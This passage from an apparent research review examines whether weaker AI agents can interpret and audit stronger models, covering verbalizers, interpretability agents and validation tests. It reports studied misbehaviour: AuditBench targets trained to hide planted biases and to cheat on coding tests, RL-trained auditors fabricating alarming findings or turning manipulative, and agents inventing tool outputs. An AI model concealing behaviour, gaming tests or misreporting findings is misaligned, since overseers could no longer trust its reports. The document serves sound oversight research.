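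A small verbalizer also takes less compute to train. For Gemma-3-12B, using Qwen3-4B instead of a copy of the target cut each pass through the data from 7.1 to 2.7 GPU-hours in the first stage of training and from 26.5 to 11.6 in the second. Reusing a verbalizer trained on another model and training only a new adapter could save more compute, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's BERTScore on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.369 to 0.346.

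### How much the answers are worth

The answers are often wrong, even when the verbalizer isn't smaller than the target. Two AI judges compared samples of 50 factual answers and 50 summaries with the original texts. They found 64–70% of the factual answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% at least partly right about the details. For summaries, the figures were 8–16% for the topic and 4–6% for the details. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* doesn't name the models in this test, but the scores on factual questions match those of Qwen3-4B reading its own activations.

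In one case, the text was about Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon. The verbalizer's output described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep Palestinian refugees out. An agent that can't see the original text would have no obvious reason to doubt that description.

The verbalizer can also do well by guessing. When the researchers removed the activation but kept the verbalizer's training, it still did fairly well on broad questions because it had learned what the answers usually look like. It did much worse on facts and summaries, so those answers depend on the activation.

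The researchers call the output a "readout" and warn against treating it as a causal explanation. As with a probe, a correct answer doesn't show that the target uses the information. Testing that still requires an intervention.

A more serious problem for using a weaker agent is that the test didn't include anything beyond a mid-sized model's understanding. Each text had at most 64 tokens, and Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and answers from the text alone, so no correct answer required more understanding than a 14-billion-parameter model has. The test therefore doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B could describe a thought that Yi-1.5-34B can have but Qwen3-4B can't.

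Verbalizers also do badly on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. One trained only on broad questions and summaries had a BERTScore of 0.143 on factual questions, which rose to 0.366 after training on facts. An agent that asks whether the target is hiding something may therefore get a poor answer even if the activation contains the relevant information. Training the verbalizer to answer that question requires cases where people already know the truth, and the verbalizer could learn to report what people would believe rather than the truth, as in the example of the diamond in the vault.

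### Why one model can read another

A matrix or a small adapter can translate between models that different companies trained separately. The usual explanation is that the models learn similar things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from text and another from images.

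Their main evidence came from comparing neighbours. For each item in a collection, they found the *k* items with the most similar activations in each model, then calculated the share that the two models had in common. If the three nearest neighbours of "Paris" are Lyon, Rome and London in one model and Lyon, Rome and Berlin in the other, the score is 2/3. On 1,024 captioned images, stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

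Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this evidence is weak. In such a small collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, so two models can agree without sharing any fine detail. When they expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score for a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that, among recent language models, those with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models.

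Others have defended a narrower version of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance agreement and concluded that models agree on which items are close to each other but not on the overall layout. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that with *k* fixed, a larger collection makes the test stricter, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found.

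This dispute matters little for a language model interpreting another language model. In the larger collections, Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models working with the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they tested how closely six language models agree on which captions within a category are most alike, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. The hypothesis is less encouraging for weak agents than it sounds, because if models converge as they improve, a weak agent and a strong target should have less in common than two strong models do.

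Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether one model can use another's activations in place of its own. A model given the prompt "The capital of Germany is" answers "Berlin". The researchers take a different model's activation on "France", convert it, and put it in place of the first model's activation on "Germany". If the answer changes to "Paris", the transfer has worked. They convert an activation *z*_A from model A into one for model B with

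*ẑ*_B = *μ*_B + *sR*(*z*_A − *μ*_A)

where *μ*_A and *μ*_B are the two models' average activations, *R* is a rotation and *s* is a single number that adjusts the scale. This conversion can't stretch one direction more than another, so it should only work if both models arrange their facts in roughly the same shape.

Across 20 pairings of models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate for transfers was 41%. The median was 55% for a *self-swap*, which uses the receiving model's own activation on "France". Random or shuffled rotations worked at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible conversions rarely did better. Four pairs of related models show the effect of size, with self-swap rates in brackets.

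| Models | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | 39% (63%) | 43% (65%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | 37% (56%) | 45% (65%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 43% (46%) | 45% (53%) |
| Gemma-2-9B and 27B | 39% (53%) | 45% (51%) |

A weaker agent has to take in the stronger model's activations, so it needs transfers from larger models to smaller ones. These worked slightly less often than transfers in the other direction in all four pairs of models, but even a transfer from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 1.5-billion-parameter one worked 38% of the time.

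Cheng and colleagues included only facts that both models could recall unaided, so these figures don't cover knowledge that only the larger model has. In a separate test, models given converted activations produced 18% of the facts they had stored but couldn't normally recall. A weak model may therefore be able to use more of what a strong one passes to it than its own answers suggest.

### What the smaller model leaves behind

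Researchers can also carry findings from a small model to a large one. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, found steering directions for concepts such as happiness, fairness and sycophancy in one model and used a matrix to convert them for another. One direction from Qwen2-0.5B produced the intended behaviour in more than 85% of answers from Qwen2-7B, which has 14 times as many parameters. The same direction worked in at most 54% of the small model's own answers.

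An agent could save effort by finding the direction for sycophancy in a small model, where experiments take less compute, then converting it and testing it in the target model. But it can only convert directions that the small model has.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained one matrix to convert a small model's activations into those of a larger model in the same family, and another to convert them back. When they sent Gemma-2-9B's activations through the space of Gemma-2-2B and back, the larger model's loss rose by 13%. The opposite round trip raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. The smaller model's space therefore loses some of what is in the larger model's, while almost nothing is lost in the other direction.

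Chen, Merullo and colleagues also converted whole sparse autoencoders. The converted autoencoders did better than random ones but clearly worse than those trained on the larger model, partly because they could cover only some of the larger model's space. Features for sentence structure, such as one active on the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Some features for meaning transferred very well, but others hardly transferred at all. The researchers suggest that a larger model may use most of its extra room for more specific meanings.

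A converted dictionary is still a good starting point. In one pair of models, training from it took 30–50% less computing than training from scratch to reach high accuracy. But an agent that used the converted dictionary without training it further could overlook the concepts that only the larger model has.

### A close relative or a stranger?

If similarity makes a model easier to read, the obvious choice of weaker agent is a smaller model from the target's own family. But a model from the same family may share the target's blind spots. For example, if the same training data taught both models to agree with whatever the user believes, the smaller model might describe the feature responsible as "being helpful", because it, like the target, doesn't distinguish agreeing with users from helping them.

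Work on *proxy models* has a similar problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, wanted to know which words in a prompt lead an expensive model to its answer. The standard method is to delete or change words in about 1,000 ways and see how the answer changes. For 50 prompts, this takes 50,000 GPT-4o queries and costs more than $100. Liu and colleagues instead ran the altered prompts through small Qwen models and used the results to explain GPT-4o.

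One method uses a small model to explain a large model's answers, after checking on a sample of the task that the small model's explanations are at least 90% as accurate as the large model's own. For each prompt, it uses the small model's explanation only if the two models give the same answer, and otherwise queries the large model. This cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by 90.5% on average. On exam questions, explanations from Qwen2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts 80.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for GPT-4o's own explanations.

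The explanations were also useful in practice. In a test on film reviews, misleading examples in the prompt had reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to below 80%. Removing the examples that the small model identified as harmful raised it to 94.0%, almost the same as the 94.2% achieved using GPT-4o's own explanations.

This is a sensible way to save money, but it sets aside the cases where a strong model does something a weaker one wouldn't. The proxy's explanation doesn't apply to those cases, and they are the most worrying ones for a safety investigator. Liu and colleagues also expect small and large models to agree less on problems that need very advanced reasoning. The method only explains which parts of the input mattered, so even a good explanation doesn't describe the target's internals.

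An unrelated verbalizer is less likely to share the target's blind spots. Li and colleagues' results suggest it is a poor choice, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* suggests that a good adapter can remove most of the disadvantage, at least for simple questions. A developer could train two small verbalizers, one from the target's family and one from another developer, and ask both the same questions. Where they disagree, the agent can run patching experiments to check which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since models from different developers learn from much of the same internet text and may lack the same concept.

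## Can a weaker agent carry out a whole investigation?

Much of an investigation consists of deciding what to study and how to test it. The agent has to decide which activations are worth asking about, and when two small verbalizers disagree about one, it has to pick an experiment that would settle the disagreement. It also has to identify the results that matter and combine them into a hypothesis.

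Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, published conversations in which these steps go well or badly. They gave language models more than 2,000 small functions and asked them to work out each function's rule by trying inputs. One function scored words by how closely they relate to road transport. GPT-4 began with six everyday words, of which only "car" scored highly, at 0.98. In the next round "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost nothing, so GPT-4 suspected transport and tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost nothing). After a final round of words such as "motorcycle" and "helicopter", it answered "ground transportation vehicles". This is close but too broad, because it includes trains, which scored low.

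Another function dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rose, with most of the drop between 5 and 7. GPT-4 ran a good experiment, testing the function at every whole number from −50 to 50, and got an output of 8.05 at 5. But it misread the results and reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0.

### The same targets, different agents

FIND had four models investigate the same functions, making it one of the few experiments that vary the agent's ability while keeping the targets fixed. For rules about concepts and facts, the language model Vicuna-13B served as the target and followed a hidden instruction, such as naming a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. To score a description, another model used it to pick the matching case out of three, so a useless description scores about 0.33. The agents either had to find inputs themselves or received ten examples, two of them related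 to the rule. Some agents given examples had to answer immediately, while others could experiment first.

| Type of rule and help given | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, experiments only | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Concepts, examples only | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Concepts, both | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Facts, experiments only | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
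| Facts, examples only | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Facts, both | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The Llama models did no better than chance on concepts when they had to find their own inputs. They averaged only 1.4 exchanges with the function per investigation, compared with 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for GPT-4, and they often made up the function's outputs instead of running it.

The examples helped a lot. With both examples and experiments, GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on concepts. GPT-4 tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which get no response from a function about arachnids. Much of the difficulty is therefore finding any input that activates the target, and a simple search through a large collection of text can do that for a weak agent.

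The examples didn't make weak agents good at experimenting, though. Letting the models experiment after seeing the examples raised GPT-4's score on facts by 0.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.04 and Llama-2-70B's by 0.02, but lowered Llama-2-13B's by 0.03. All four models are now very old, and even GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current agents.

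MAIA, a 2024 agent for image-recognition networks, has a built-in search for examples. Atkinson and Feucht describe its tools, which include ones for finding the images a neuron responds to most, generating an image from a description, and editing an existing image. MAIA can use a neuron's top images to form a hypothesis, such as that the neuron detects a dog on grass, and then test it by editing out the grass. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of a one-step labelling method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a general-purpose model far more capable than the networks it studied.

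### Which step suffers most

Khan and colleagues measured the steps separately. They ran their agent, HYVE, using four different models with the same 84 small circuits as targets, and people graded some of its intermediate work on a scale from 0 to 2. The three commercial models averaged 1.94 for whether a hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and the much smaller Qwen-3-Coder-30B scored 1.41. Qwen often started from a correct but general observation, then added unsupported details, such as a role for each neuron.

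The other grade measured whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.41, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.24, and Qwen scored 0.71, about half the average of the others. In one bad plan from the benchmark, an agent proposed that a component recognises spam by combining information from earlier words, when it actually checks each word on its own. The agent's test replaced activations at the positions of spam words and switched off one neuron, so it didn't test whether the component used earlier words.

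Qwen's code worked more often than GPT-5.4's, so running experiments was not its weakness. A weak agent may therefore produce many working experiments that don't test what it believes. Qwen got little out of testing, since removing that stage only lowered the share of circuits whose purpose it identified from 25% to 24%. The share fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude, and from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4, whose code often crashed.

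Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran their agent, InterpAgent, on models of different strength. Each model labelled features in one of Google's Gemma 2 models, then revised each label up to four times after running tests. The system ranked each original label and its revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

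These percentages exaggerate the benefit of revision because there can be four revisions and only one original. If all five labels were equally good and unrelated, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. If the revisions were near copies, it would be about 50%. The comparison between agents is more informative, and the small model benefited least from its own experiments. Claude's lead over Gemini means little because Claude labelled only 60 features.

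InterpAgent also reduces the searching its language model has to do. Given a request such as "find features for Spanish", it runs Spanish and other texts through the target model and uses a standard statistical test to pick out features that respond more to the Spanish texts. The language model then keeps between 0.2% and 4% of these candidates. A weak agent could use the same test, although it might throw out the wrong candidates.

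The strong agents ranked differently on the most realistic target. Khan and colleagues gave three of them a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. The researchers left out Qwen, the weakest agent, because it had done so badly on the small circuits.

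### Finding a behaviour nobody has named

HYVE starts with a circuit, and InterpAgent starts with a feature or a topic. A developer worried about a new model may have only a suspicion that something is wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tests this open-ended kind of investigation.

The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each target, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B. These behaviours include withholding information from users who might harm animals, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained some targets on sample conversations showing the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They also trained each target not to admit to the behaviour, using one of two methods, the second of which was more effective. With 14 behaviours, two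 types of training data and two methods for preventing admissions, there were 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 targets.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of every target in each of 13 settings, or 896 per setting.

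| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of three tools for getting text outside the usual chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model: text completion | 58.0% |
| The same, with a helper model: writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same, with a helper model: starting the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
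| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools gave mixed results. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training against disclosure. The rate stayed at about 34% on the matching targets that had learned from conversations. On targets with the more effective training against disclosure, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Success with any tool depended heavily on the target. The average across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of targets to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

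A white-box tool could still make a large difference in individual cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the target about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools with helpers, so it didn't need to look inside the target.

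The agent had a generous allowance of ten guesses, all of which a developer would have to check, and it knew there was something to find. It was also stronger than its target. Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku 4.5's size, but the model came out almost a year after Llama 3.3 70B and is better on general benchmarks. Even so, the agent missed nearly two thirds of the planted behaviours when it could only chat with the target.

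### From what a tool reveals to what the agent concludes

Several tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did little to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the reason is that the agent often didn't use the tool it was given. It never used the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the investigations where it had it. The agent with the plain tool succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the version with a helper reliably exposed.

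The helper, a second copy of Haiku 4.5, fixes this by writing 20 or 100 varied prompts, running them all on the target and giving the agent the results. The increase from about 35% to 58% therefore came without a stronger model taking part in the investigation, which is a promising result for using weak agents. However, people designed the setup, and they used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge which versions of a tool gave useful evidence.

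Evidence can also distract an agent. With reports from Petri, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as without them, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. The reports helped it spot a target that defers to users even when they are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But it noticed the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 by chatting. Steering towards honesty hurt the results more because steered targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those.

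Better tools help less when the agent fails to form the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never found the cheating. In another case, Petri's reports clearly described a target becoming increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

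Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy, but finding the right hypothesis among so many is hard. In HYVE's small circuits, where a component has one of a few simple jobs, the weak agent fell furthest behind in designing tests. When the agent has to find an unknown behaviour, coming up with the hypothesis is probably the bigger obstacle.

### Training a small agent to investigate

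AuditBench used Haiku 4.5 without further training. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026) reports training the same model to be a better auditor. Haiku 4.5 practised on targets whose hidden behaviour came from their instructions, and training rewarded the better investigations. It then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and generally more capable model that did not have this training.

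Their first two rewards failed. One scored the auditor on how concerning the target's behaviour looked, and the other on whether the auditor found the planted behaviour. The trained auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established, probably because neither reward depended on the quality of the evidence. The first reward gave a higher score for pressuring a harmless target into saying something sinister than for correctly finding nothing, and the second gave the same score for guessing the planted behaviour as for demonstrating it.

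Training worked when a judge model compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and rewarded the better one, so a dramatic transcript could be judged against a careful one. Rosu and Wang also found they had to include targets with nothing planted, because otherwise the auditor reported too many problems that weren't there. These targets made up half of the training in the best version. With them, the auditor scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms. Its investigations also became more realistic, with their realism score rising from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6.

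Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by the strategy the auditor used. The best auditor had learned to run controlled experiments. It varied the wording and the situation and treated each answer as a data point, rather than pushing for a confession. To check for favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, for example, an auditor of this kind might show the target the same mediocre essay twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as somebody from another company. Only the difference between the answers matters, so the target can't hide the favouritism just by denying it, and a judge can compare the two transcripts to see the evidence for the conclusion. The auditor trained for the planted behaviour alone became aggressive and manipulative.

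This is the best evidence so far that skill at investigating can be partly separated from general ability. It is limited as evidence for weak agents because Opus 4.6 had no comparable training, and a trained Opus might well pull ahead again. Besides learning how to investigate, Haiku may have learned some of what the judge scores highly. But the improvement carried over to different software for running the agent and to AuditBench's targets, which are harder and have their behaviours trained in.

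Training alone may not give a much smaller agent everything it needs to investigate a model. *Circuit Detective*, a hackathon project that its maker describes in *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?*, trained Qwen3.5-2B to study toy transformers. The agent had to find an important attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. It could view a ranking of heads, switch off a head to check whether the behaviour weakened, and submit an answer.

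At first, the task was always to name the same head. Training raised the success rate from 10.4% to 79.2%, but the agent had mostly learned to submit the top entry of the ranking. The maker then gave full reward only if the agent had first switched off the head it submitted and this had a visible effect. Under one version of this reward, the agent submitted the right head 83.3% of the time but never had the causal evidence for it. Under a stricter version, it ran the experiment in 95.8% of attempts but submitted an answer in only 2.1%.

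The final version of the agent scored 97.7%, on a measure that also counted its evidence, for a target where the top-ranked head is a decoy. But the maker had changed the environment so that it sent the agent a message after every candidate had been tested, with an instruction to submit and the head to name. Most of the improvement came from imitating worked examples, which was enough to get the agent to 94.9%. When the important head varied from one target to the next, the agent couldn't learn both to test and to submit. It also failed almost completely on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with far fewer parameters than the agent. The agent had learned to carry out a routine on one toy network, and an ordinary script could do the same.

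Strong agents can also skip collecting evidence when they aren't required to. Khan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate 31 of their circuits without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the circuits' purposes as often as before, but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the target. A fixed sequence may matter more for a weak agent, whose untested guesses are less likely to be right.

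### Reading the weights directly

At the opposite extreme, a very strong agent can sometimes reach the right answer without running experiments. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools. Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. In another experiment, it found a fault in the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B that made the model's reasoning loop. Editing 0.016% of the weights, or roughly 128,000 numbers, raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

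A weak agent would be at a hopeless disadvantage if interpretability came to depend on feats like these. But Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a skilled human researcher could have done the same. The game network's input is a 10 by 10 grid with five channels, which have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each square in each channel connects to 32 units, which accounts for 16,000 of the weights. Three lines of Python can add up how strongly the network attends to each square in each channel. For Breakout, the resulting picture shows the player in a horizontal line along the bottom of the screen.

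Astra had to do this arithmetic without a computer. A weak agent with Python could run the calculation in code and would only need to recognise the picture. Astra did have Python when it worked on the faulty Qwen model. It wrote four pairs of texts, measured which weights contributed to the looping, and reduced those weights until the looping stopped. Goedecke points out that this is a standard approach. A weaker agent could follow it if somebody told it that looping was the problem, although working out how to isolate the cause takes more skill than running the code.

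Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that the evidence in Takehi and colleagues' eight experiments is uneven. Some of the experiments cover thousands of trials, and others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The networks in all eight are so much simpler than Astra that the results can't show whether Astra could read the weights of a model like itself.

### The pairings that are missing

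Researchers could test weaker agents directly by having a series of progressively less capable agents investigate the same stronger target. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *When No Benchmark Exists*, where auditor models questioned target models about safety in Norwegian. The models ranged from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, with GPT-5 as an even stronger auditor. But the researchers excluded every pairing in which the auditor was less capable than its target, because they expected such an auditor to be unreliable. That may be true, but they couldn't test it without those pairings.

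In the pairings that were tested, stronger auditors gave lower safety scores to both normal models and deliberately unsafe versions. Once GPT-5 was included, the choice of auditor affected scores nearly as much as the choice of target. With other factors held constant, the target accounted for about 46% of the remaining variation in scores and the auditor for about 39%. A developer who relies on a weak auditor may therefore overestimate the model's safety.

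An auditor's general ability matters, but so do other things. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that two frontier models, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, gave widely different estimates of how often the same DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested nine models on telling sabotaged AI research from honest research, and found a correlation of 0.59 between general capability and success. Researchers at Transluce have trained investigators to find prompts that bring out harmful behaviour, but they specified the behaviour in advance, which removes the hardest part of an open-ended audit.

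No target in the table clearly exceeds its agent in general ability. The closest case is Llama-2-13B investigating simple rules that a model of its own size carried out.

| Agent | Target | Which is stronger, and by what measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B in FIND | Hidden rules run by Vicuna-13B | About equal in parameters | 0.34 on concepts without examples, where chance is 0.33 |
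| GPT-4 in FIND | The same rules | Agent, in general ability | 0.56 on concepts without examples, 0.89 with them |
| GPT-4V in MAIA | Image-recognition networks | Agent, in general ability | Judges slightly preferred its descriptions to human ones |
| GPT-4o mini in InterpAgent | Features of Gemma 2 models | Agent, in general ability | A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B in HYVE | 84 small circuits | Agent, in parameters | Identified the purpose of 25% |
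| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in HYVE | A circuit in Llama-3-8B | Agent, in general ability | Described 8 of 10 components correctly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B with planted behaviours | Agent, in general ability | 35.5% by chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 after auditor training | Models with behaviours planted by instruction | Unclear, as the post doesn't name the targets | 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Opus 4.6 |
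| Qwen3.5-2B in *Circuit Detective* | Toy transformers and GPT-2 small | Agent, in parameters | 97.7% on one toy network with heavy prompting, almost nothing on GPT-2 small |
| GPT-6 Astra | A game network with 17,253 weights | Agent, in parameters and general ability | Named the game from the weights alone |

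## How can anyone tell that a weaker agent's explanation is right?

In most experiments on investigating agents, the researchers know the right answer before the agent starts, but a developer who uses a weak agent to study a new model doesn't. The developer can compare the agent's explanation with the views of human experts, use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs, or change something inside the model and see whether the effect matches the explanation. The developer can also plant a known answer in another model and measure how often the agent finds it. A wrong explanation can pass any of these tests and a right one can fail, especially if the checker is weak too.

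### Right predictions, wrong cause

Suppose a toy model completes sentences like "The year after 2023 is". Two of its neurons, A and B, always have the same activation, which is the number of years since 1900 divided by ten, or zero if the text contains no year. The model computes its answer as 1900 + 10A + 1 and ignores B. An agent describes each neuron as "holds the year, which the model uses to work out the next one", which is true only of A.

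| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on "2023" | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Activation on "2000" | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Activation on "pizza" | 0 | 0 |
| Answer to the 2023 prompt, using the neuron's value from the 2000 prompt | 2001 | 2024 |

The description predicts both neurons' activations perfectly, but it is false for B. Swapping in an activation from another prompt reveals the error in one run, whereas testing on more text never would, because the two neurons have the same activations on every input.

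Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, that real explanations have this problem. They took 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a far weaker model, and tested them on new sentences. All 300 had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and the descriptions covered only half of the words and phrases that did. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

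These descriptions had scored well because OpenAI tested each one on only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that none of the five random texts contains it is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. The description will almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

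Huang and colleagues got worse results from a causal test, in which they swapped activations between prompts in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but neurons chosen by a simple correlation with the relevant words did much better than either.

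Interventions can also make a correct label look wrong, since changing a neuron may have no effect if other neurons carry the same information. Huang and colleagues never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, though changing large groups did.

Some descriptions are too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. A weak agent unsure of its answer can easily use such wording, so it should have to state what would *not* activate the feature as well as what would.

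### Agreement with experts

Haklay and colleagues tested their Claude Opus 4.1 agent against six analyses published by human researchers. The analyses cover circuits in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and LLaMA-7B, all much weaker models than the agent. In one task, the model being studied has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent described what the components of each circuit do, and a judge model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the experts' descriptions.

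The agent came fairly close to the experts, but so did a one-shot system, in which the same Claude model received a fixed batch of experimental results and described the component in a single pass. By this measure, the 6,382 tool calls the agent made over the whole study gave it almost no advantage over the one-shot system.

Haklay and colleagues then examined the measure itself and found some of the expert accounts doubtful. Researchers had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. But on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would get a lower score for disagreeing with the experts.

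The scores in the comparison also didn't depend on how good the experiments were. To check whether a head handled only people's names, the agent had tried sentences like "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot system couldn't run such a check, but it got the same score if it reached the same answer.

Then there was memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the individual heads and their jobs from the published paper. It had never mentioned recognising the task during its investigation. To see how much it relied on memory, they replaced each experimental result with a mixture,

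(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

and raised α from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence. Below that it hardly fell, either because Claude could still see the pattern through the noise or because it already knew the answer.

A weaker agent may have read the same papers, so its agreement with experts could be just as misleading. For a new frontier model, there are no expert accounts to compare its explanation with.

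Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither experts nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. A head has one set of weights that decides where it looks (called KQ) and another that decides what it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately, measure how far the model's predictions move, and average the two:

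distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The *silhouette score* then shows whether the heads that an agent has grouped together really are close. For each head, let *a* be the average distance to its own group and *b* the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4 scores 0.5, and a head in the wrong group scores below zero.

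| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | One-shot groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

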